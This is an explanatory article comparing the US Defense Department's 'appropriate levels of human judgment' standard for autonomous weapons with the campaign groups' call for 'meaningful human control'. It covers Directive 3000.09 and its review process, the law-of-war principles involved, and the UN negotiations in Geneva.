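# "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" in autonomous weapons policy

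## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the two phrases

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" are competing descriptions of what people must still do when a weapon can choose and attack targets by itself. The US Department of Defense made human judgment its standard in 2012. Article 36, a British group that works to prevent unacceptable harm from certain weapons, proposed meaningful human control to diplomats the following year, and campaign groups and many governments now want a treaty that requires it. Supporters of both phrases have met at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, where their disagreement over wording is partly about whether these weapons need new law.

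### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to apply force to it. Identifying, selecting and engaging a target are the weapon's critical functions, and the definition depends on them alone. An aircraft that navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks what it fires at. A device with no computer in it, on the other hand, can qualify. Landmines are a rudimentary case according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate to promote the law of war. (The US directive on autonomous weapons leaves mines out.)

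Once a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or radar reflections, and it strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of warship. That person does not know exactly which object it will hit, or when or where.

A remotely piloted drone works differently. Its operator may be on another continent but still steers the aircraft, watches its camera feed and chooses what to strike.

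A homing missile is a harder case, because it steers itself after launch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the US directive, classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous because a person selected the particular tank or ship and the missile only has to reach it. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and their classification depends on how the crew uses them. The crew's tactics and procedures have to make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only targets the operator has already selected. On this reasoning, a crew that fired the same missile towards a road where tanks might turn up would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

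The Department of Defense therefore distinguishes between a particular group of targets and a class of them. An operator who picks out one formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but an operator who tells the weapon to attack a certain model of tank has not. The United States (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander "did not know of" at activation. UN negotiators made much the same distinction on 4 September 2026, when they agreed a working characterization of lethal systems. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A system that chooses from a category counts as autonomous.

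The agreed text covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the word "capable" makes the definition broad. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it and any of several launchers may fire, it may not be possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. That problem remains unresolved, but the United States, the ICRC and the Geneva text largely agree on the basic idea of an autonomous weapon and differ on what people must do with one.

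### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the loop labels to the American categories. A weapon with a person *in* the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does. A weapon with a person *on* the loop selects and engages targets itself, while an operator watches and can stop it; many ships carry guns of this kind to defend against incoming missiles. When everyone is *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The directive's glossary does not use the loop terms. It treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they too can select and engage targets without further input.

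The labels are convenient, but they describe a person's place in a sequence and leave out what that person understands. Article 36's 2013 briefing for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but doesn't decide anything. Someone on the loop may have a working off switch but no time to use it if the weapon selects targets and fires faster than a person can react.

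Article 36 also discusses the sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander chooses an area shortly before launch, and the shell searches it for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, then strikes the first match. The commander is out of the loop after release, but may know a good deal about what is in the area if it is small and the search is short. This commander can understand more about the coming strike than the person with the button does. That knowledge has limits, because a tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine.

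### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, although it does not mention them outside the rules on mines. Most of the debate concerns three of its principles.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Whether something is a lawful target can change quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to move troops. The enemy may attack the bus while it is being used this way, but not after it returns to carrying civilians.

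Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose one radar station stands on an empty hilltop and an identical one stands beside a crowded clinic. Both are military objectives, but attacking the second may be unlawful because of the people it would kill in the clinic.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that protect civilians: checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and stopping if something turns out to be wrong. Each step is required only as far as it is feasible at the time. A drone crew that learns the lorries it is tracking carry refugees must call off the strike if it still can.

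People owe these duties, and a weapon has none, however good its software. The law binds states and armed groups, but these act only through people, and the treaty rule on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Both camps agree on this. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the ICRC insists that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

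A soldier who aims a rifle judges one target at the moment of firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge, at activation, every strike it might make across its whole area for as long as it stays active. This is difficult because circumstances can change after activation. A bus full of soldiers at noon, when a commander activates the weapon, may be full of schoolchildren at three, when the weapon finds it. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what might trigger it breaks existing law, because the attack is indiscriminate. The ICRC still wants new rules, partly because states disagree about what the existing ones require.

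### The Geneva talks and the rule of consensus

The main forum for that disagreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework convention with general provisions and five protocols on particular weapons. Any party may propose another protocol. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the favorite precedent of supporters of a new treaty because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

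Informal CCW meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2017), the treaty's members decided in December 2016 to set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked on the subject since 2017. Its latest mandate was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), so delegates could negotiate wording on human control before agreeing whether it would become law.

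Consensus means only that no state formally objects, and a state may join it while holding serious reservations about the text (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*). Turkey did so on the last day of the GGE's September 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the report's references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. States can therefore all agree to a text while disagreeing about whether it requires anything new of them.

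The same rule gives each member close to a veto. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers' participation, so the members had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Two years later, the convention's Review Conference gave no mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because of opposition from the United States and Russia (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). States can get around such a block by moving to another forum. After Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

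Much also depends on what kind of document the negotiators produce. A CCW protocol legally binds only the states that join it. In July 2023, UNODA counted 126 states in the convention, 119 in its protocol on undetectable fragments and 97 in its protocol on explosive remnants of war. A political declaration sets out what governments endorse or intend, and a government that ignores one may be embarrassed but breaks no legal obligation. The US State Department issued such a declaration on military AI and autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Talks first meant to produce a binding instrument can also end in a political framework, as Ebo and Prizeman recall happened with the 2001 UN conference on small arms.

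### The two phrases, word by word

The American directive requires the department to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is an instruction to the government's own military, and the department can rewrite it. Article 36 asked states to work out what constitutes "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and its supporters want the answer in a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a campaign tally from the November 2026 conference, gives an idea of the demand for such a treaty, although a government can want one without wanting this wording.

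Judgment is something a person does. A commander weighs what he or she knows about the area, the weapon and the mission, and can finish before the weapon is launched. Control is a relation between a person and a weapon or its effects. A person has control only to the extent that what happens depends on what he or she does or intends.

Human judgment and human control can each exist without the other. A commander may study an area for a week and then release a weapon that strikes a different village because its software is faulty. The commander exercised considerable judgment but ultimately had no control over the strike. An operator who has an abort button but cannot interpret the screen has a kind of control, but no judgment to guide its use.

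In practice, "judgment" and "control" are closer in meaning than these examples suggest. The Congressional Research Service contrasts human judgment with manual control, explaining it as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. But Article 36 counted limits on area and time, which a commander sets beforehand, among the main determinants of control, so it was not asking for manual control. Conversely, the key issue in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) is that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That requirement concerns what the weapon does, and many people would call it control.

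The two phrases also differ in scope. "The use of force" can cover a whole operation, so a single careful decision at the start might satisfy the American wording. "Individual attacks" is narrower and seems to require attention to each strike. How much narrower depends on what counts as one attack, and lawyers disagree about that when a single activation leads to several strikes. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation.

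Both adjectives are evaluative, so anyone applying them has to decide how much judgment or control is enough. "Appropriate" ties the amount to the circumstances, and the plural "levels" allows for many different amounts. "Meaningful" sets a minimum that excludes a person who only presses a fire button, but it does not specify how much more control is needed. Weapons law can be more exact. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions. But the law of war also requires commanders to apply vague terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, so vagueness alone does not disqualify either phrase.

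Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording left vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. The Geneva drafts, which for years combined the two nouns as "human judgement and control", may be an example. One question is whether the two phrases require different things of a commander or a weapons designer, or whether the same weapons would be allowed under both. Another is whether their vagueness lets a government endorse human control without accepting a ban on the weapons it wants to build.

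## "Appropriate levels of human judgment": the US Department of Defense standard

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense order to its own offices and armed services. It is part of one sentence near the beginning, and the glossary does not define it. The rest of the directive sets rules for design, testing and approval, which in practice determine how much judgment an American weapon must leave to people.

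### Versions from 2012 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted it. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), would have expired after ten years unless renewed. In May 2017 the department updated some titles and references, which it described as an administrative change. The 2017 version does not contain the expiry clause.

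By 2022 parts of the directive were out of date, mostly in minor ways. One of the three posts responsible for approving new weapons no longer existed, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The department had also begun to write about "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining them. CSIS saw no need for a broad rewrite. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a new version on 25 January 2023. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, written for the department's news service, Garamone (2023) attributed the revision to new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment, and reported that the core was the same. The sentence about human judgment is identical except that "shall" became "will", but some changes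 further down matter more.

President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a reissued directive, so the January 2023 version is the latest known, although the department may have replaced it without an announcement.

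A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) feared that an update might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. His reasons were largely military. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his warning that a hastily fielded weapon might hit American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts US forces. The host government might then close its bases to US forces, so an adversary could try to cause such an accident. On this view, the directive's procedures protect American forces as well as civilians.

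### What designers have to build

The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. It deals with users' duty of care in a separate paragraph, so an officer who uses a weapon thoughtlessly can breach that duty even if the weapon's design meets the requirement.

The directive also requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. (The 2012 version mentioned only time.) For example, if a commander intends a drone to search one valley for radar transmitters for forty minutes and a strong wind carries it into the next valley, it must stop attacking or get more input from the operator. Article 36 also wanted limits on time and place, but here the commander's intention determines the limits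 and the department sets no maximum, so a commander who intended a week over a whole province would also satisfy the clause.

The operator's screen and controls must be easy for a trained person to understand. They should show the system's status, which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not mean that an operator has to be at the controls when the weapon attacks.

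Engineers verify and validate the hardware and software, checking that they meet their specifications and suit their purpose. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Software updates also need testing, in case they have damaged a safety feature. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the department can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

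In the 2012 text, these measures were meant to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated. In the 2023 text, they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. This is a more realistic description of what tests of complex software can establish, but someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that avoided them by never firing would not meet the standard. Much of the testing depends on the department's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

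### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's rules on design and testing apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within its scope, which excludes cyber weapons and mines. Only some of the covered weapons also need approval from senior officials, and the directive's definitions determine which.

The design rule on appropriate levels of human judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but a panel of senior officials does not have to check whether it was followed. The category is broader than its name suggests. Software may find possible targets, identify and track them, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and choose the moment to fire, so long as the operator keeps control over the decision about which to engage. The directive itself uses the phrase "operator control" here, so the department does not avoid the word "control" altogether.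 An operator who accepts a computer's first suggestion after two seconds has still selected a target under this definition. A launcher that can also switch to a mode in which it picks its own targets normally goes to the panel.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that its operators be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so having an off switch is not enough. The department exempts such weapons from senior review when they protect inhabited bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many incoming weapons for the crew to handle. To qualify for the exemption, they must also target only materiel (military equipment), which includes equipment with people inside, such as an attacking aircraft with a pilot on board.

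The 2023 revision widened this exemption. The previous Department of Defense text exempted supervised weapons only if they defended crewed platforms or installations, and they could not select "humans as targets". The new version also covers networked defenses, in which the weapon may stand some distance from the base it protects. It adds weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, and for these it drops the condition that the attack be time-critical or overwhelming. This may be the most important change, given how many drones modern armies use. The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal and non-kinetic force to equipment. It was already in the old text, which gave certain kinds of electronic attack as an example.

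An exemption depends on how the weapon is used, so a commander with a supervised gun exempted for convoy defense cannot send it to hunt vehicles without the approval an offensive weapon would need. The program that builds an exempt weapon must also document why it is exempt, before development and again before the weapon enters service.

The 2023 text dropped a rule requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prevent the weapons from selecting targets by themselves after losing contact with their operators. The loss is smaller than it looks, because a drone built to pick its own targets once an enemy jams its radio has an autonomous mode and so needs senior approval under the current definitions. Senior officials could arguably have approved such a drone under the old definitions too. Still, the 2012 text set a default for what should happen when communications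 failed, which is now left to the reviewers.

### The two reviews and the waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the US military, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

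At the first review, the weapon is still largely a plan. The officials verify that its design will allow appropriate human judgment under the military's expected procedures for planning and carrying out its use. They check that the weapon can stay within the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

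For the second review, the department must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment, and must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions. The officials verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings or data, and that lawyers have finished reviewing it. A working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers and Joint Staff officers supports the officials and can advise an armed service on whether its weapon needs a review.

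Engineers can research and prototype an autonomous weapon without senior approval until formal development begins. For a major program, that happens at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing a technology to engineering a product. Smaller programs reach the equivalent point after a preliminary design review. A prototype still needs approval before any operational use, because that counts as fielding. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different. When engineers update software every few weeks, whether the weapon needs new reviews depends largely on which changes they consider substantial.

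In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews at the request of any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review, and the 2023 version omits that exception. A weapon fielded under a waiver still needs a legal review, because the waiver covers only the requirements for senior approval, and the directive separately requires the armed services to conduct a legal review of any autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. The rules on design and testing also still apply. Under a waiver, however, nobody at the senior level checks whether the service has met these requirements.

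Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review process is. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon's later statements were more ambiguous. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. With so little published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a design because it left people too little judgment.

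### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, including some who work for the US military. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, wrote after leaving government that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite this nonexistent rule (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). CSIS had found an American officer making the same mistake before the revision, and a Pentagon official has since repeated it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A government that thinks the United States already requires an operator to approve each attack will misjudge how far apart the two sides are in the Geneva talks.

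The directive also bans no class of weapon. The senior officials can approve even a weapon that would select individual people and kill them, but it must first pass both reviews because it cannot qualify for the exemption for supervised defenses.

The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment", though it does define terms as technical as "state transition matrix". Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that the directive lays out a process for thinking about these weapons and reviewing them, but does not give overarching guidance on what the department's policy on autonomy is. He was speaking before the 2023 revision, but his description still fits. An engineer can learn from the directive whom to ask about a proposed weapon and what evidence to bring, but not what level of autonomy the department wants.

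The existing definitions may be falling behind the technology. They assume a discrete weapon, but the software that connects sensors, analysts and launchers increasingly finds and chooses targets. CSIS wants the department to treat that whole chain, from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions. The choice affects who must review what. If each component counts separately, the target-finding software might escape senior review because it fires nothing, and the missile might escape it because it attacks only the targets it is given.

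### The American case for a flexible standard

The working paper on human-machine interaction that the United States gave the Geneva group in 2018 defends the word "appropriate". It says the term is flexible because there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" that suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, operations, and even the functions of a single weapon, some of which a computer performs better than a person. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles over open ocean may need less human judgment than a munition that looks for army vehicles near a market. A single rule for both could either make the gun useless or give people in the market little protection.

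This is a good argument against requiring the same level of human involvement everywhere. It is a weaker argument against requiring any minimum, because a rule can set a modest minimum for all weapons and require more where civilians are at risk. The law of war already combines a fixed ban on attacking civilians with a duty to take precautions that vary with the circumstances.

The Americans also argue that more human involvement can produce worse results. Their paper cites defensive systems such as Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on ships, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand. Making the gunner aim would add delay and error, and sailors could die as a result. The argument is convincing for this kind of weapon, because an incoming missile can be identified by its speed and course, and a crew can usually tell in advance when it is likely to face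 one. The argument is harder to extend to a weapon whose main difficulty is telling fighters from civilians, because aiming quickly and accurately does not stop it from choosing the wrong person.

The department also argues that requiring judgment is better than requiring control, because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, approving each strike it recommends by reflex. Article 36 used almost the same example, a person with a fire button, to explain why control has to be *meaningful*. Since both sides reject this arrangement, the example gives little reason to prefer either phrase, but it is a strong argument against a rule that requires only an operator's approval of each attack.

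If judgment does not have to happen at the moment of firing, people can exercise it during planning. The first senior review covers judgment in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", which include the choice of weapon, target type, area and duration. A staff with a day to study maps and intelligence may well decide better than an operator with five seconds and a blurred image. Planning also works when the enemy is jamming the radio. If people had to approve each attack, the enemy could disable the weapon by jamming.

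Knowledge gained in advance goes out of date, and does so faster in a town than at sea. The problem is harder for engineers, who can decide years ahead that a weapon should ignore everything except a certain radar signal, but cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a particular strike, because that depends on who is near the radar that day. Judgment at the design stage can therefore supplement a commander's assessment but not replace it. The directive's limits on time and area help keep that assessment current, provided the commander chooses tight ones.

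The American position rests on the idea that a sound procedure can substitute for a definition. Horowitz emphasizes senior review, and the legal affairs site Lawfare praised the 2023 version for making it clearer which weapons need more scrutiny. Courts have applied terms such as "reasonable care" for generations without an exact definition, but they publish their decisions, and over time people learn from those decisions what the term requires. The Pentagon's reviewers apply "appropriate" in private. Even if they apply it well, allied governments, campaign groups and engineers at companies that have never been through a review have no body of cases from which to learn what it means.

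### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign organization that wants a treaty on these weapons, reviewed the new version three weeks after its release. It accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Ten years earlier, it had welcomed the original directive as the first public policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

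Supporters and critics differed somewhat on how much the policy had changed. Human Rights Watch found that the department had revised its policy without radically changing it. Scharre (2023), in his CNAS guide to the new text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, described it as the first major policy update since 2012. Both descriptions are fair, because the new text kept the principle and the two reviews but expanded the exemptions and added rules on AI.

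The directive has the least to offer its critics on ethics. It incorporates five principles for military AI: systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles concern how well a system works and whether people stay in charge of it. They do not address the objection that no machine should ever select a human being to kill. The department's implicit answer is that the commander who activates the weapon makes the decision and the machine carries it out. Whether that description is fair depends on how much the commander knew about the people the weapon would strike.

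The legal objection has more to do with the directive's status as internal policy, which binds only the Department of Defense and not, for example, the Central Intelligence Agency. The president needed only a memorandum to order its revision. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to replace the law of war, which applies to every American agency, and that it adds checks the law does not require. Lawfare called the 2023 version an important step towards balancing the speed of adoption with safety and ethics. These are reasons to value the directive as internal policy, but they do not answer critics who want obligations that a later administration cannot easily remove.

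Accountability is a problem even when everyone follows the directive. Suppose senior officials approve a weapon, testers find it reliable, and a trained commander uses it with care, but it still destroys a school bus. The directive does not establish which of them should answer for the deaths. Trump's 2026 memorandum partly addresses this, since commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under it, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). However, this may place the blame on someone who could not have foreseen the failure.

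Both sides of the security debate fear an arms race. Campaigners see this as a reason for common limits, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some American military leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The directive can reduce the risk that an enemy tampers with an American weapon, but it cannot restrict anyone else's weapons.

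Congress may resolve at least one of these complaints. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop them on its own authority. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require systems to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected their targets. NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't detail what the human judgment would look like. But the bill would be stricter than the directive in one respect, because the directive allows senior officials to approve a weapon that nobody can supervise once it is active.

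## "Meaningful human control": the case made by campaign groups and scholars

Five months after the Pentagon issued its directive, Article 36 criticised British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less categorical. A 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, and added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" as long as it could show that the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

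Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a reply to both statements. The group published the paper on 23 April, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the 2012 American directive had already used the term "human control", so only the word "meaningful" was new.

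The word "meaningful" was necessary because "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Nobody expects an army to release a weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, so a government could keep Lord Astor's promise with practically any weapon. Article 36 wanted the operator and planners to have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reasons the system has suggested a particular object as a target. It also wanted a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for what happens.

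In the example Article 36 gave diplomats that November, a person presses a button to fire when a light comes on. This person takes a positive action, and a government could declare them accountable, but someone who sees only a light has no basis for ever deciding not to fire. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the example to a 2012 article by the philosopher Peter Asaro and compares the button-presser with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers to find the target, and a computer then guides the missile. But the pilot knows something about the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and can use this to judge whether firing is lawful. A person can therefore have meaningful control even with a great deal of machinery between the decision and the target.

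### Why "over individual attacks"

Article 36 called for human control over individual attacks because the law of war requires judgments about individual attacks. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, set out the argument in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016. Article 36 argues there that a weapon that strikes objects with a certain heat pattern is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and that a commander has to anticipate the results when deciding whether the attack is lawful. Since the same object can be a lawful target at one time and not at another, the group concludes that a person has to assess each objective in the circumstances at the time, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

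An attack can include several strikes. If a commander knows that six armored vehicles are parked in one field, a weapon that hits all six is plausibly carrying out a single attack. If the same vehicles are scattered across a province, the commander knows much less about what surrounds each one, and at some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Article 36 does not define that point and admits that existing law does not either.

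This uncertainty is the group's main reason for wanting a new rule. As weapons become able to search larger areas for longer, armies may start to treat a whole operation as one attack and assess it only once. The total expected civilian harm might look acceptable even if some of the strikes would have been unlawful on their own. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, therefore place the requirement at the tactical level, the lowest at which anyone has to make a legal judgment. A general's approval of a campaign does not satisfy the requirement for the officers who carry it out.

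For the same reason, Article 36 does not trust national weapons reviews to solve the problem alone. Reviewers ask whether a weapon can be used lawfully, but the answer depends on what counts as an "attack", and the weapon may encourage a broader reading of that term.

The treaty rule on precautions refers only to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A government could reply that an officer who approves a long search over a wide area meets that description, and the text does not clearly rule out that reading. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit on autonomous weapons, so its argument is stronger as a case for a new rule than as an interpretation of existing law.

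Many people who adopted the phrase dropped its ending. By 2014, UNIDIR had noticed that some speakers meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over their critical functions. Dropping the ending changes what the phrase requires. A manufacturer could claim to provide control over a system by making it reliable, but reliability does not show that anybody thought about a particular attack.

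### The four elements of 2016

By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its original requirements into four "key elements" of human control. It meant them to apply together, so a weapon could fully satisfy one and still leave people with too little control.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users must be able to predict how it will respond and understand how it works, and its failures should not cause the harm they wanted to avoid. This rules out a weapon that only its programmers understand, or one that attacks at random when a sensor breaks. In a 2017 paper on weapons reviews, Article 36 warned that machine learning might produce unstable or uncertain analysis inside a system, in which case the weapon that reviewers approved might not behave like the one that soldiers later use.

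The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where the weapon will operate. Knowing the technology includes knowing everything that matches the target profile, whether or not the commander wants to hit it, and how wide an area the warhead affects. A weapon fails this test if nobody has studied what its sensors might mistake for a tank. It also fails if its search area is so large, or its search so long, that the commander cannot know who will be there. Article 36 argues that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer time always means less control. But a commander might understand a large stretch of sea better than a small part of a city. The requirements can also offset one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might be acceptable if its users confine it to a smaller area for a shorter time.

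Human judgment and action must be timely, and there must be a potential for timely intervention. An officer who launches a weapon on the basis of week-old surveillance does not meet this requirement, however carefully he or she studied the pictures. For a weapon that stays active for a long time, Article 36 says some means of stopping it "may be necessary". This does not demand an off switch on every weapon, so it allows shells that nobody can recall. Roff and Moyes weaken the requirement further by saying that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process might intervene in place of a person. An automatic cut-out is a sensible safety feature, but it is hard to see how it provides *human* control at the moment it operates.

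Finally, there has to be accountability "to a certain standard", both for the commander and for the organizations that build and maintain the weapon or supply the intelligence. This rules out an arrangement in which the commander blames the software, the manufacturer blames the commander, and neither is held responsible. Roff and Moyes add that people take more care when they expect consequences.

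Much of this resembles the American directive's rules on testing, controls, time and area. Article 36 does not reject the directive's term, "judgment", either. In 2017 it described control as "the mechanism by which human judgement is transmitted" into the way a technology functions. On this account, a commander's judgment comes first and control puts it into effect. The two positions differ mainly in who decides what is enough. The directive leaves the limits to the commander's intention and the Pentagon's reviewers, whereas Article 36 wants states to agree on a legal obligation and on guidance for assessing weapons against it.

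### The campaign's legal arguments

Human Rights Watch is a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which calls for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Human Rights Watch made its fullest case for human control in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to the Geneva delegates written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The memorandum defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so banning these weapons amounts to requiring that control. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles might escape the ban even though it selects and engages targets by itself, because its crew arguably has meaningful control.

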